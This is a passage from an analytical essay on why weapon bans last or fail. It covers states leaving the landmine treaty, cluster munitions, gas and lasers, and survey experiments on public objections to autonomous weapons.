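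Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the convention a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. President Volodymyr Zelensky nevertheless signed a decree on 29 June 2025 to withdraw, and in July the government told the UN that it was suspending the treaty during the war. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted by Global Rift, says that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

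Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) calls Ukraine's suspension of the treaty unlawful. That seems right, since a promise never to use mines "under any circumstances" applies in war, and the drafters wrote the withdrawal clause for this situation. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) describes Ukraine's own use of mines as a grave breach. When Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that Ukrainian rockets had scattered mines over the occupied town of Izium, officials answered that Ukraine respected its obligations, but by 2025 Ukraine was openly defending its need for mines.

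The United States never joined the treaty, but it had been moving towards it. In June 2022 the Biden administration limited American use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean peninsula. In November 2024 it went against the spirit of that policy by sending mines to Ukraine. A photograph in Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) shows survivors protesting against this at a treaty conference in Cambodia. In a memo dated 2 December 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the 2022 policy. According to the Washington Post, the memo ended the geographical limit and let regional commanders authorise use.

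### What reasons did they give?

None of these governments denied that mines maim civilians. The four defence ministers said that threats to states bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their armies needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". In the same statement they promised to keep following international humanitarian law and protecting civilians, and Finland's leaders promised to use mines responsibly.

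Those promises imply that careful armies can keep the harm small. The five states are still bound by the 1996 Geneva rules, which require them to record minefields, mark many of them and use mines that a metal detector can find. They have in effect gone back to the compromise that campaigners rejected thirty years ago. The United States relies more on the design of its mines to limit harm. The mines it sent to Ukraine have battery-powered fuses that stop working within two weeks.

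The claim about careful armies has some merit. The campaign took its worst evidence from Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan, where armies and guerrillas scattered mines without maps for years. Finnish mines harm nobody in storage, and the army would lay them only if Russia attacked. But marking works best for minefields that soldiers prepare before an invasion. At a December 2025 press conference hosted by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the Monitor's researchers described armies delivering mines by drone. Nobody can fence off a place where a drone has just dropped a mine. After the war, the defenders' own citizens would walk on that land. Mines and unexploded ordnance may contaminate almost a quarter of Ukraine's territory.

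The promises were secondary, though. The governments left mainly because they thought defence outweighed the objection to mines, which they did not refute.

The war in Ukraine also made mines look more useful to armies. Russian minefields helped to stop the Ukrainian offensive of 2023, and The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports that analysts thought mines could help Ukraine slow Russian advances. Blagden's finding that mines had never decided a war no longer did much to reassure states that might be attacked next. Supporters of the ban can answer that many of the mines that stopped Ukraine's vehicles were anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, and that drones now cause many of the infantry deaths. But Russia often attacks in small groups on foot, which anti-vehicle mines don't stop. Nobody seems to have published a study like Blagden's for this war, so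 it is unclear how much the banned mines add to a defence.

Other members objected to the departures, but mostly only verbally, and Human Rights Watch urged governments to condemn the departures more strongly. The five departing states were democracies that feared a neighbour, they gave notice as the treaty required, and few of their allies wanted a quarrel. Landmines carry a weaker stigma than gas, which probably made leaving easier, and each departure weakens that stigma further.

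### Cluster munitions

Governments copied the Ottawa method for cluster munitions, whose bomblets often fail to explode and then act much like mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. Campaigners again based their case on casualties. In Lebanon in 2006, Israel fired bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism whose makers claimed a failure rate below 1 per cent. Specialists who examined the ground afterwards found a rate of 5 per cent or more, which helped persuade negotiators not to exempt such bomblets from the ban.

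They did exempt munitions with fewer than ten bomblets, provided each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms and can detect and engage a single target, then disable itself if it finds none. Germany and Sweden were among the countries that made such weapons for destroying tanks. Governments thus dealt with a weapon that killed indiscriminately by allowing a version that finds its own target. That exemption should trouble anyone who objects on principle to machines finding their own targets, although it concerns vehicles and not people.

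Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first member to withdraw. Its reasons were similar to those it later gave for leaving the landmine ban. Poland, Finland, Estonia and Latvia had never joined the cluster munitions treaty. When the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, it too defended them partly on the basis of their design, saying that no more than 2.35 per cent of the bomblets would fail to explode, against 30 to 40 per cent for Russian ones.

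### Would a dignity argument have held them?

Rosert and Sauer's advice to campaigners suggests that a ban based on dignity might have been harder to leave. If the case against mines is that they do too much harm for too little benefit, governments may reconsider when the benefit rises. Marking minefields and fitting mines with self-destruct devices would not answer a dignity-based objection, because even a perfectly fenced minefield kills whoever enters it without anyone deciding that this person should die.

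The dignity objection would probably not have kept Finland and Poland in the treaty. It mostly concerns enemy soldiers, because the harm to civilians is already a strong argument on its own. Governments that had put defence ahead of the deaths of children were unlikely to change course to spare invading soldiers an indignity. Finnish and Polish politicians would have had to tell voters that they were giving up a means of defence out of respect for Russian infantry. The comparison with artillery would also have been awkward for them.

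The treaty's legal form would have mattered even if the landmine ban had rested on dignity. Dignity prevailed in the German airliner case because it is protected by a constitution that judges enforce and parliament may not amend on this point. The Ottawa Convention would presumably still have let members leave on six months' notice.

These five states still accept other absolute bans. None has proposed leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention, although Ukraine accuses Russia of using tear gas in thousands of attacks, and they could argue, as with mines, that the enemy uses the weapon. One possible reason is stigma, and another is that no one seems to have asked for gas, whereas Finnish and Polish generals asked for mines.

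## What explains which weapon bans last?

The five governments that left the landmine treaty have stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the weapons, or the objections to them, must differ in some way. The comparison below covers the four cases, with a question mark wherever the evidence would also support another answer.

| | Crossbow | Poison gas | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines |
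|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ground | Offence to God, perhaps bloodshed (?) | Honour, civilised standing and harm | Harm to soldiers | Harm to civilians |
| Measurable harm | Much like that of a lance or axe (?) | Low for masked troops, severe for others | Few deaths, incurable wounds | Mostly civilian, continues after wars |
| Military usefulness | High | Limited (?) | Low (?) | Modest in 1997, higher since 2022 (?) |
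| Substitutes | Few | Many | Many | Some (?) |
| Ease of verification | Easy | Fairly easy since 1997 | Hard | Easy to find mines, hard to date them |
| Fear of retaliation | None | Strong in 1939–45 | Weak (?) | Weak |
| Breaches | Constant and open | Repeated, usually denied | None proved | Few by members, some denied |
| Present state | Dead | In force, with alleged mass breaches in Ukraine | In force, barely tested | In force, five members gone |

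The council of 1139 said only that shooting Christians was hateful to God. Its concern with bloodshed is an inference from the peace rules it renewed. Opponents of gas combined an old, honour-based rule against poison with talk of civilisation and fear for people in towns. Campaigners against lasers pointed to soldiers blinded for life, and campaigners against mines pointed to farmers and children.

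A crossbow bolt probably caused no worse a wound than an axe, though nobody at the council compared them. Gas killed a smaller share of its victims than shells did, provided the victims had masks. Blinding lasers would have killed few people directly, but doctors could not have repaired the injury. Mines stand out because most of their recorded victims are civilians, many of them hurt after the fighting ended.

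Military usefulness is the hardest factor to judge. The crossbow was clearly useful, since kings kept buying it in bulk despite the ban. Masks and wind limited what gas could do, but Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that it at least forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, aim and see. The laser prototypes were heavy and few senior officers supported them, but nobody built enough of them to find out how useful they were. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, argue that by the 1990s newer technology could guard borders and slow troops better than mines could, except possibly in Korea. Countries that border Russia now disagree.

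The medieval canon covered the ordinary bow too, so a king who obeyed it had little left to use in a siege. An army that gave up gas still had high explosive, and one that gave up blinding lasers still had dazzlers and guided weapons. Armies that give up anti-personnel mines keep anti-vehicle mines, soldier-fired Claymores and drones, but it is unclear whether these stop small groups on foot as well as a minefield does.

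Some weapons are easier to detect than others, and a crossbow was visible to anyone. Inspectors can visit chemical plants, and laboratories can identify gas in soil, though proving who released it may take years. A blinding laser is hard to tell from a rangefinder, and Protocol IV, which bans blinding lasers, has no inspections. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts the chemical treaty with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no verification system. The Soviet Union was building a new secret biological programme when it signed the convention. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that agreements on military AI may bring little security without credible verification. But the laser ban has held without verification, so verification probably matters most when somebody badly wants to cheat.

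Fear of retaliation helped keep Britain and Germany from using gas against each other in the Second World War. Both sides already had crossbows, so neither had anything to fear from using them first. Armies had a milder version of the same fear about blinding lasers, because they worried that poorer enemies would soon have cheap copies. Reciprocity worked against the mine ban, because Russia's mass use of mines gave its neighbours a reason to leave the treaty.

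### Does honour outlast harm?

None of the four bans rested on dignity in the sense that opponents of autonomous weapons now use the word. The cases can therefore only help us compare bans based on honour with bans based on harm, and anyone who claims that bans based on dignity last longer has to rely on the evidence about honour.

Gas is the best evidence that bans rooted in honour last longer than bans based on harm. The rule against poison, the oldest of these limits and the one most clearly rooted in honour, grew into the ban on gas, which is the most complete. The case against mines rested most plainly on harm, and states are now taking mines up again because they weigh that harm against defence, as one would expect.

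The crossbow ban could count as evidence for either side. In the popular story, it was an honour-based ban that failed. On the better reading, the council wanted less bloodshed, which makes it closer to a failed harm-based ban. With only four cases, one doubtful classification is enough to reverse the result.

The laser ban counts against the claim, since campaigners argued mainly from harm and nobody has proved a breach. Mines have drawn objections based on both honour and harm, so the two can be compared for a single weapon. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, writes that mines first offended soldiers' sense of honour because they relied on surprise and deception and the victim set them off. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, add that opponents in the nineteenth century condemned mines as barbarous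 and cowardly, but that armies gradually accepted them. The honour-based objection had faded long before the harm-based one led to a treaty.

Lawyers have also found honour hard to apply to weapons. Watts considers it perhaps the vaguest principle in weapons law. Its main modern form is the ban on perfidy, which means killing by abusing the enemy's trust, for example by pretending to surrender. In 1974 some experts wanted to define certain weapons as perfidious in themselves, but others thought the wording too ambiguous to enforce, and most preferred to condemn treacherous uses of a weapon.

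Military usefulness explains which bans last at least as well as whether the objection was based on dignity or harm. Rulers ignored the ban on the crossbow, which they wanted very much, while no state has demonstrably broken the ban on blinding lasers, which armies hardly wanted. Usefulness also fits the changes in how well states kept a given ban. Governments mostly broke the gas ban against people without masks, on whom gas worked best, and some members left the mine treaty after a land war had made mines look valuable again.

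A ban can itself make a weapon less useful. Price and Tannenwald argued that opposition to gas between the wars discouraged officers from preparing to use it, and a weapon that nobody develops remains awkward to use. Some of a weapon's apparent uselessness may therefore result from the objection to it.

Japan largely did without firearms for 250 years. After Tokugawa Ieyasu took control in 1603, the government gathered the gunsmiths in one city, paid them salaries and ordered very few guns. Honour was part of the reason, since samurai, who made up 7 to 10 per cent of the population, regarded the sword as the soul of their class. But Scharre and Lamberth think politics was decisive, because Japan had weak neighbours and almost no internal wars. When American warships with far heavier guns arrived in 1853, Japan soon abandoned this restraint. Henry VIII of England limited guns to the rich in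 1523 but lifted the restriction within twenty years because he was at war with France.

### Weapons that resist regulation

Watts, an American law professor and reserve army lawyer, looks mainly to the weapons themselves to explain which bans last. He identifies six traits that make states more or less willing to accept a rule.

Effectiveness matters most, whether a weapon wins battles or reaches enemies that nothing else could. Incendiary weapons inflict terrible burns, and campaigners have long opposed them, but armies are still allowed to use them against soldiers. Watts attributes this largely to fire's ability to get inside bunkers. States are also reluctant to give up weapons they have already bought in large numbers. They have been less consistent about new weapons, accepting early limits on gas but not on nuclear weapons.

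How well doctors can treat a weapon's wounds also affects how easily states can regulate it. Surgeons are used to bullet wounds, and ordinary bullets have resisted regulation. Glass fragments don't show up on X-rays, so surgeons have to cut to find them, and states agreed with little argument to ban weapons that injure mainly with such fragments. Watts also finds that powerful states often try to ban weapons that threaten their position, as Britain did with submarines, but nearly always fail. A bad public reputation also makes a weapon easier to regulate.

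Lasers fit this account well, because few armies had them and nobody could treat the injury. The crossbow fits too, though Watts goes beyond the evidence when he says the council was protecting mounted nobles. Mines were effective and common, which should have made them hard to ban, but sustained campaigning stigmatized them so much that most states gave them up. On Watts's account, an objection can overcome a weapon's usefulness, at least for a time.

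The weakness in Watts's account is that he doesn't say how much each trait counts. Poison threatened kings and other leaders, so by his account it should have resisted regulation, yet the rule against it is among the oldest. He replies that poison threatened political order more than military order, and that strong signs that a weapon will tolerate regulation can outweigh signs that it will resist. This leaves enough freedom to explain almost any outcome after the fact. Watts admits that politics, religion, timing and personalities may matter more than the weapon's traits.

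Watts applied his model in *Autonomous weapons* (2016) and found signs of both tolerance and resistance to regulation. He thought the resistance was stronger, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. He considered an early, widely ratified treaty unlikely, and none exists ten years later.

### Clear lines and fear of reprisal

Scharre and Lamberth, who wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research centre, distinguish whether states want a limit from whether it can work. How much states want a limit depends on how horrible the weapon seems compared with its military value. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but some states value them too much to give them up. Whether a limit can work depends on how clear the line is, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether each side can see what the other is doing, and how many states have to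 agree. Earlier bans also help later ones, as the rule on poison helped the rule on gas.

This scheme counts cruelty, danger to civilians and threats to the social order all as horribleness, so it cannot show whether bans based on honour last longer than bans based on harm. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans usually hold better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, which suggests that the form of a rule matters more than the reason for it. Campaigners who argue from harm can still ask for a complete ban, as the landmine campaign did.

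Scharre and Lamberth also hold that fear of reprisal, not world opinion, restrains armies in wartime, and that it hardly matters whether an agreement is legally binding. That seems too strong, since by the summer of 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate and the United States still didn't use gas. They acknowledge elsewhere that a state's own sense of what is acceptable can hold it back.

Three other limits help to test these ideas, all of them based mainly on harm.

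In 1899 the Hague conference banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, because they make wider wounds. Britain objected that it needed them in colonial wars and that armies would turn to larger calibres instead. It joined in 1907, but the United States never has. Police forces now use these bullets widely, because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. This undercuts the claim that the extra injury is useless, yet armies have mostly kept to the rule. Lena Trabucco of the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies takes the rule as evidence of how fragile the law is when enforcement is weak. Exceptions are growing, and American forces have used the bullets in hostage rescues. But ordinary bullets serve most soldiers well enough, so armies lose little by obeying.

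The law of naval war required a warship to warn a merchant ship and put its crew in safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for the merchant crew. Early in the First World War, German captains mostly followed the rules. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines. In February 1915 Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles where its submarines could sink merchant ships without warning, and in May one of them sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people. Germany held back for a time after American protests, but in January 1917 it declared unrestricted submarine warfare against Britain. At the Washington naval conference after the war, the American delegation received about 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restraints and 4,000 against. Governments wrote the old rules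 into new agreements in 1930 and 1936, but no major navy kept to them throughout the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

**Bombing from the air.** The 1899 conference also banned dropping projectiles from balloons for five years. When governments renewed the ban in 1907, France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, claiming that the law protected only undefended cities. Hitler at first ordered attacks only on military targets in Britain, which could hit back, and kept the decision on terror raids for himself. On 24 August 1940 German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed.

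The limits on bullets, submarines and bombing all rested on harm, but only the one on bullets held, so the ground of the objection can't explain the difference. Armies could obey the bullet rule by buying a different bullet, while submarine captains had to risk their boats to obey theirs, and bomber crews could not reliably hit a factory without hitting the houses around it. Leaders could also keep gas locked in depots, but bombers flew every night, and one navigational mistake could start an escalation.

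### How much seven cases can show

Six rows of the table describe possible causes, from the stated ground to the fear of retaliation. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, but the table covers only four cases, or seven if we add bullets, submarines and bombing. Many explanations will fit so few cases equally well.

The cases aren't independent, because diplomats modelled later bans on earlier ones. They also include only the famous attempts and leave out objections that never reached a conference. Whether a ban seems to have lasted also depends on when it is judged. In 1988, after the attack on Halabja, the gas ban looked close to collapse, and in 2024 the mine treaty had never lost a member.

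A few cases can still disprove general claims. Harm-based limits don't always fail, since the bullet rule has lasted more than 120 years, and honour-based objections don't always last, since the one to mines faded. Historians can also study each case closely, including the reasons governments gave for leaving a treaty. But the record can't show how much the grounds for a ban affect how long it lasts, and it contains no test of a weapons treaty based on dignity.

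### What the campaigns had in common

Rosert and Sauer's 2020 article compares the campaigns against lasers and mines with the one against autonomous weapons. It examines how campaigners described the problem, whom they recruited and where they sought a treaty.

The campaign against autonomous weapons attracted much the same support as the earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. All three had the backing of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, which Rosert and Sauer consider gatekeepers because weapons that these organisations neglect, such as depleted uranium, seldom reach negotiations. But no government was willing to lead the campaign against autonomous weapons, whereas Sweden and France had led on lasers and Canada on mines.

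Describing the problem was a bigger difficulty. People can easily picture a blinded soldier or a child who has lost a leg, but autonomy leaves no characteristic wound, and engineers can add it to almost any weapon, often without changing how the weapon looks. The name "killer robots" attracted journalists but made the subject sound like science fiction, an impression that had also delayed action on lasers. In 2020 there were no photographs of victims. The Zaporizhzhia strike of 2026 has since killed people, but apparently because of a navigation error.

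Rosert and Sauer made three recommendations:

- Campaigners should lead with human dignity and give less prominence to the claim that the weapons are indiscriminate.
- They should ask for a duty to keep meaningful human control over weapons, which would avoid having to define a forbidden category.
- They should press the CCW to decide by majority vote before they take the talks elsewhere.

As Horowitz and Macdonald had already pointed out, the recommendation on human control moves the argument from what an autonomous weapon is to what "meaningful" control means. Rosert and Sauer say that consensus is a tradition that the CCW doesn't strictly require, while Watts says that every party must agree before it can add a protocol. The parties were still deciding by consensus in November 2026.

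The comparison gives the advice on dignity little direct support, because neither successful campaign led with it. Rosert and Sauer also compared only successes, so they could not check whether failed campaigns had done the same things. They acknowledge that their method cannot rank the factors behind success or show which combinations are enough. They argue instead that the message has to fit the weapon, and that a complaint about accuracy is a poor fit for a machine that keeps getting more accurate.

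This is reasonable, but it conflicts with another of their criteria, that an effective message is simple, concrete and emotional, and connects to things like fear and bodily harm. "Mines maim civilians" meets that standard much better than a claim about the moral status of a soldier who dies instantly. They still expect the public to recoil from autonomous weapons, and surveys can test that prediction.

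### Claims that evidence can and cannot overturn

Sceptics can check a harm-based claim. An officer who thought mines indispensable could search the conflicts in Blagden's study for one that mines had decided. This is probably why harm-based campaigns could win over people who did not share the campaigners' values, including retired generals.

Because arguments from harm rest on evidence, opponents can answer them with evidence of their own. Haldane cited the casualty figures for mustard gas, and makers of self-destructing mines cited their claimed failure rates. But people who argue from harm can also defend their objection by showing that a technological fix doesn't work outside the laboratory. Specialists in Kuwait and Lebanon, for example, found that self-destruct devices failed far more often than promised.

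Nobody can check a dignity-based claim by measuring a weapon's accuracy, because the claim doesn't depend on accuracy. Campaigners therefore have no evidence to show a defence ministry that doesn't already accept the claim.

The immunity of dignity arguments to evidence would matter most if bans usually failed because someone had refuted the case for them, but none of the four bans failed that way. Church lawyers narrowed the crossbow ban, and governments that used gas mostly denied it or made excuses. The states that left the mine treaty decided that defence mattered more, as they could also have done if the treaty had rested on dignity. Police experience with expanding bullets comes closest to a refutation, but armies still mostly obey that ban.

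Refuting the objection to a weapon seems to weaken a ban more while governments are still writing the rules. Governments made exceptions for self-destructing mines in 1996 and for target-seeking cluster weapons in 2008 because the objection was to the harm older versions did. They are still writing the rules on autonomous weapons, so Rosert and Sauer's warning about a technological fix matters more now than it would after a ban.

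## Do people object to machine killing itself or to its mistakes?

Rosert and Sauer expect the public to recoil from autonomous weapons, and Sparrow's argument from convention depends on that reaction. Polls have found widespread opposition since 2013, but a poll that only asks whether people support or oppose the weapons can't show why. Someone who expects the machines to hit civilians and someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill will both answer "oppose".

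Survey experiments can separate people who object to machine killing itself from people who object to its mistakes. Researchers describe the same attack to randomly chosen groups and change one detail, such as how often the machine hits the wrong person. If people stop objecting once the machine makes fewer mistakes than a human, their objection rested on harm. If they still object, they have some other ground, which may or may not be dignity.

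### The polls since 2013

openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* describes the first poll, run by the American political scientist Charli Carpenter. Of 1,000 Americans, 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 53 per cent backed the campaign for a ban. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published in January 2019, reports that opposition had risen from 56 to 61 per cent in two years. Indians supported the weapons by 50 per cent to 37, and Israelis split evenly. In a December 2020 poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 62 per cent of people in 28 countries were opposed and 21 per cent in favour, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021).

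In the newest large survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (January 2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The lowest-rated use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain.

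This doesn't show that opposition has collapsed since 2020. The earlier polls were about "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while the new question was about a defensive system attacking "enemy units", which need not be people.

American surveys from 2018 and 2020 give little sign that people are getting used to killer robots, which Sparrow conceded might happen. *Adopting AI* (2023) reports that people who knew more about AI were more willing to support every autonomous application studied except weapons. Opposition to military uses grew slightly between the two surveys.

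### Adding a military reason

Michael Horowitz, another American political scientist, suspected that the early polls overstated the opposition. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he asked Americans a version of Carpenter's question but also described situations in which autonomous weapons would be more useful to the army than the alternatives, and opposition weakened substantially. Carpenter disputed his conclusions in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), and Horowitz defended them in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016).

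A survey question that simply asks whether people oppose autonomous weapons records their first reaction, but people who dislike all war will also say they oppose them. A question that gives a military reason for using the weapons makes people weigh that reason, but it presents only one side of the argument.

News about other countries has a similar effect. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey of 2,500 Americans, support for such weapons rose among people who learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. The news did not reduce their support for international cooperation to limit AI in war, so many people seem to want both the weapons and the limits.

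### Changing the error rate

The most direct test is a June 2022 survey of 999 Americans, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023). Respondents read about a UN-mandated force fighting the jihadist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could send one of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one, and a computer program would choose it for the other. Respondents had to say which drone they preferred.

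The researchers told some groups what earlier operations had shown about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The first percentage below comes from the article, and the others are approximate, calculated from its odds ratios.

| Risk of hitting civilians, as described | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No information | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Modestly higher with a human pilot | about 61% |
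| Much higher with a human pilot | about 66% |

Given a choice between two equally accurate drones, about 87 per cent of people wanted the human pilot, compared with 93 per cent of those who got no information. If people cared only about mistakes, the first group should have split almost evenly. Nearly all of the aversion therefore remained at equal accuracy.

A forced choice between otherwise identical options doesn't show how strong the preference is, though, because someone who slightly prefers a human pilot gives the same answer as someone who would never accept the machine. The third group had to accept a modestly higher risk to civilians to keep the human pilot, and most chose the machine. For most respondents, the aversion seems to be real but easily outweighed.

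Roughly a third of respondents kept the human pilot even when the machine was much safer for civilians. Raising the pilot's risk from modest to high made no significant difference, which suggests that these people weren't weighing the risks. Some may hold the principle that Rosert and Sauer recommend, that only humans should decide to kill. Others may not have believed the risk figures.

Disbelief probably explains some of the result, because people expect machines to make more mistakes. The team asked another 300 Americans to guess the risks in the same scenario. On average, they estimated a chance of hitting the wrong people of about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to choose the pilot, so expected errors can't explain the whole result.

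Science fiction may encourage people to expect errors. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether it affects opinions of killer robots in a 2018 survey experiment, and their answer, given in the subtitle, was "Yes and No". The familiar film plot, in which robots escape human control, is about harm and has little to do with whether an accurate machine under human control violates the dignity of the person it kills.

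Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues later repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Mind over Metal*, with Anja Dahlmann as a fourth author. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk to civilians shifted opinion in similar ways in all four countries. Support was higher in China than in the other three. Whether the machines were used against terrorists, as in the Nigerian scenario, or against an aggressive state made no significant difference to support.

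### What reasons people give

Respondents in the 2022 experiment explained their choice in their own words. Most of those who had no information about risk and chose the human pilot wrote about mistakes, saying for instance that a person could better tell civilians from insurgents. Only 8 of the 216 people in that group worried about who would be responsible. When the team told another group that officers would answer for unlawful deaths, support for the autonomous drone did not rise significantly.

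A smaller number objected on principle. One wrote that if a drone kills people, "it needs to be done by human hands". Another wrote that "Humans have compassion, computers don't", which is close to Heyns's point about mercy. Nobody used the word "dignity" or complained that the machine treats people as objects.

People give different answers when they choose from a list than when they write their own. In the Ipsos poll of December 2020, 66 per cent of the weapons' opponents agreed that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line". Fewer agreed that the machines would be unaccountable (53 per cent) or worried about technical failures (42 per cent). It is easy to agree with a moral statement on a list, and many who do may not have thought of it themselves. But people also leave their principles unstated, so the written answers may understate how many objected on moral grounds.

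A moral objection can also be about harm. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two rounds of a large American election survey to separate how strongly people see the issue as moral from what they object to. Moral conviction was common, but some opposition depended on results, especially whether civilians would be protected. Someone can think it deeply wrong to use a machine that kills children by mistake, yet accept the machine if it stops doing so. In an earlier draft, Horowitz and Maxey (2020) called this reaction "moral outcome" and distinguished it from "moral instinct".

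The Prague team also asked about dignity directly, in a survey of 1,037 Americans. Of these, 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to, but 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between the two deaths. People who thought killing by machine less ethical were more likely to choose the human pilot, while those who thought death by machine less dignified were not.

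A second test gives dignity a little more support. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the original respondents said how far they agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also judged whether an autonomous execution machine in a prison would violate prisoners' dignity more than existing methods. People whose three answers averaged higher were somewhat less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but the link was no longer significant in the groups that had read that the machine was more accurate. The average is also a rough measure of concern for dignity, since someone could believe that only humans should kill humans for reasons of accountability or honour.

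In their nine-country survey of 2026, Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition to lethal autonomy with statements such as the claim that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. This opposition had almost no connection with people's views of military AI in general, but people who held it were less willing to accept the fully autonomous system. Believing that AI benefits society had an effect about four times as strong in the other direction.

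Rosendorf and colleagues conclude that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove more reliable than humans. They therefore share Rosert and Sauer's worry about relying on the argument about errors, but advise combining both arguments because that one persuades more people now. Their results also suggest that campaigners should avoid the word "dignity" with the public and say instead that a person should decide, as the principled objectors themselves wrote.

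### Does the stigma against gas hold up better?

Experiments on chemical weapons show a stronger aversion. *How moral foundations shape public approval of nuclear, chemical, and conventional strikes* (Smetana and Vranka, 2021) reports two experiments in which people were more averse to chemical strikes than to nuclear or conventional ones. *The lesser evil?* (2023), which they wrote with Rosendorf, tested 2,350 Americans and Britons. In an imaginary war with North Korea, 43 per cent approved of conventional bombing, 21 per cent of nuclear strikes and 14 per cent of chemical strikes. Varying the expected civilian deaths from at least 25,000 to as many as 160,000 made no significant difference to approval.

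Respondents knew that nuclear weapons would kill more civilians than chemical weapons. In a follow-up survey, they were much more likely to link chemical weapons with "rogue states" and terrorists, and nuclear weapons with modern powers. This fits Price's view that the stigma against gas is about which states count as civilised.

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) provide the clearest comparison with the drone experiment. In January 2023 they showed 1,046 Americans pairs of possible strikes on a Russian or Chinese weapons factory. They randomly varied the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths to estimate how each affected approval, which respondents rated from 1 to 5.

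- A conventional strike with a 65 per cent chance of success scored about 2.8, while a chemical strike with a 95 per cent chance scored about 2.3.
- A chemical strike that killed "some" people scored about 2.1, roughly the same as a conventional strike that killed "a massive amount" of people.

Switching from conventional to chemical weapons lowered approval more than going from the lowest casualty level to the highest, by the article's own estimates, although the article names casualties as the strongest influence. Fear of retaliation doesn't seem to explain the lower approval of chemical strikes, since respondents thought China about equally likely to retaliate after either kind of strike, but the survey didn't measure how severe they expected the retaliation to be.

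The preference for human pilots mostly disappeared when autonomous weapons were modestly more accurate, while the aversion to gas persisted despite large differences in deaths and effectiveness. The comparison is imperfect because respondents chose between options in one study and rated them in the other, and Allison and colleagues did not include autonomous weapons. Respondents may also have assumed that gas causes more suffering, whatever the death toll. Still, the results show that public aversion to a weapon can become largely independent of how many people it kills. The aversion to gas followed a century of treaties and condemnation, so the results don't show that a new objection would be as persistent.

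Cluster munitions do not carry the stigma that chemical weapons do in the United States, which never joined the treaty banning them. Respondents rated cluster munitions only slightly below conventional weapons, and fewer than a third strongly supported a ban, compared with more than two-thirds for chemical weapons.

Some of the opposition to chemical weapons is insincere. In *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021) used a method that hides individual answers. They gave everyone a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, but some people's lists included an extra statement about using chemical weapons. The difference between the groups' averages shows what share of people agreed with that statement. They found that between 10 and 17 per cent of Americans misreported their views on chemical weapons when asked directly.

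People hide an opinion when they expect others to condemn it, so such concealment is evidence that the stigma works. But it also means the norm has less private support than polls suggest. A summary by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022) warns that a shock to national security could lead the United States to break its promise not to use gas, much as the attacks of 2001 weakened its commitment to the ban on torture.

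### From opinion to policy

In the experiments, researchers tell respondents how accurate the machine is, and respondents have no reason to doubt the source. In real disputes, the army or manufacturer supplies the figures and opponents contest them, as happened with self-destructing mines. The Prague team also gave the risk for a single strike, which leaves out any harm from armies carrying out more strikes.

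Most of the evidence comes from Americans who take surveys online. In the Prague team's main sample, 63 per cent had a university degree, against 48 per cent of the American public. None of the samples came from a country under attack, such as Ukraine, where people's answers might be very different.

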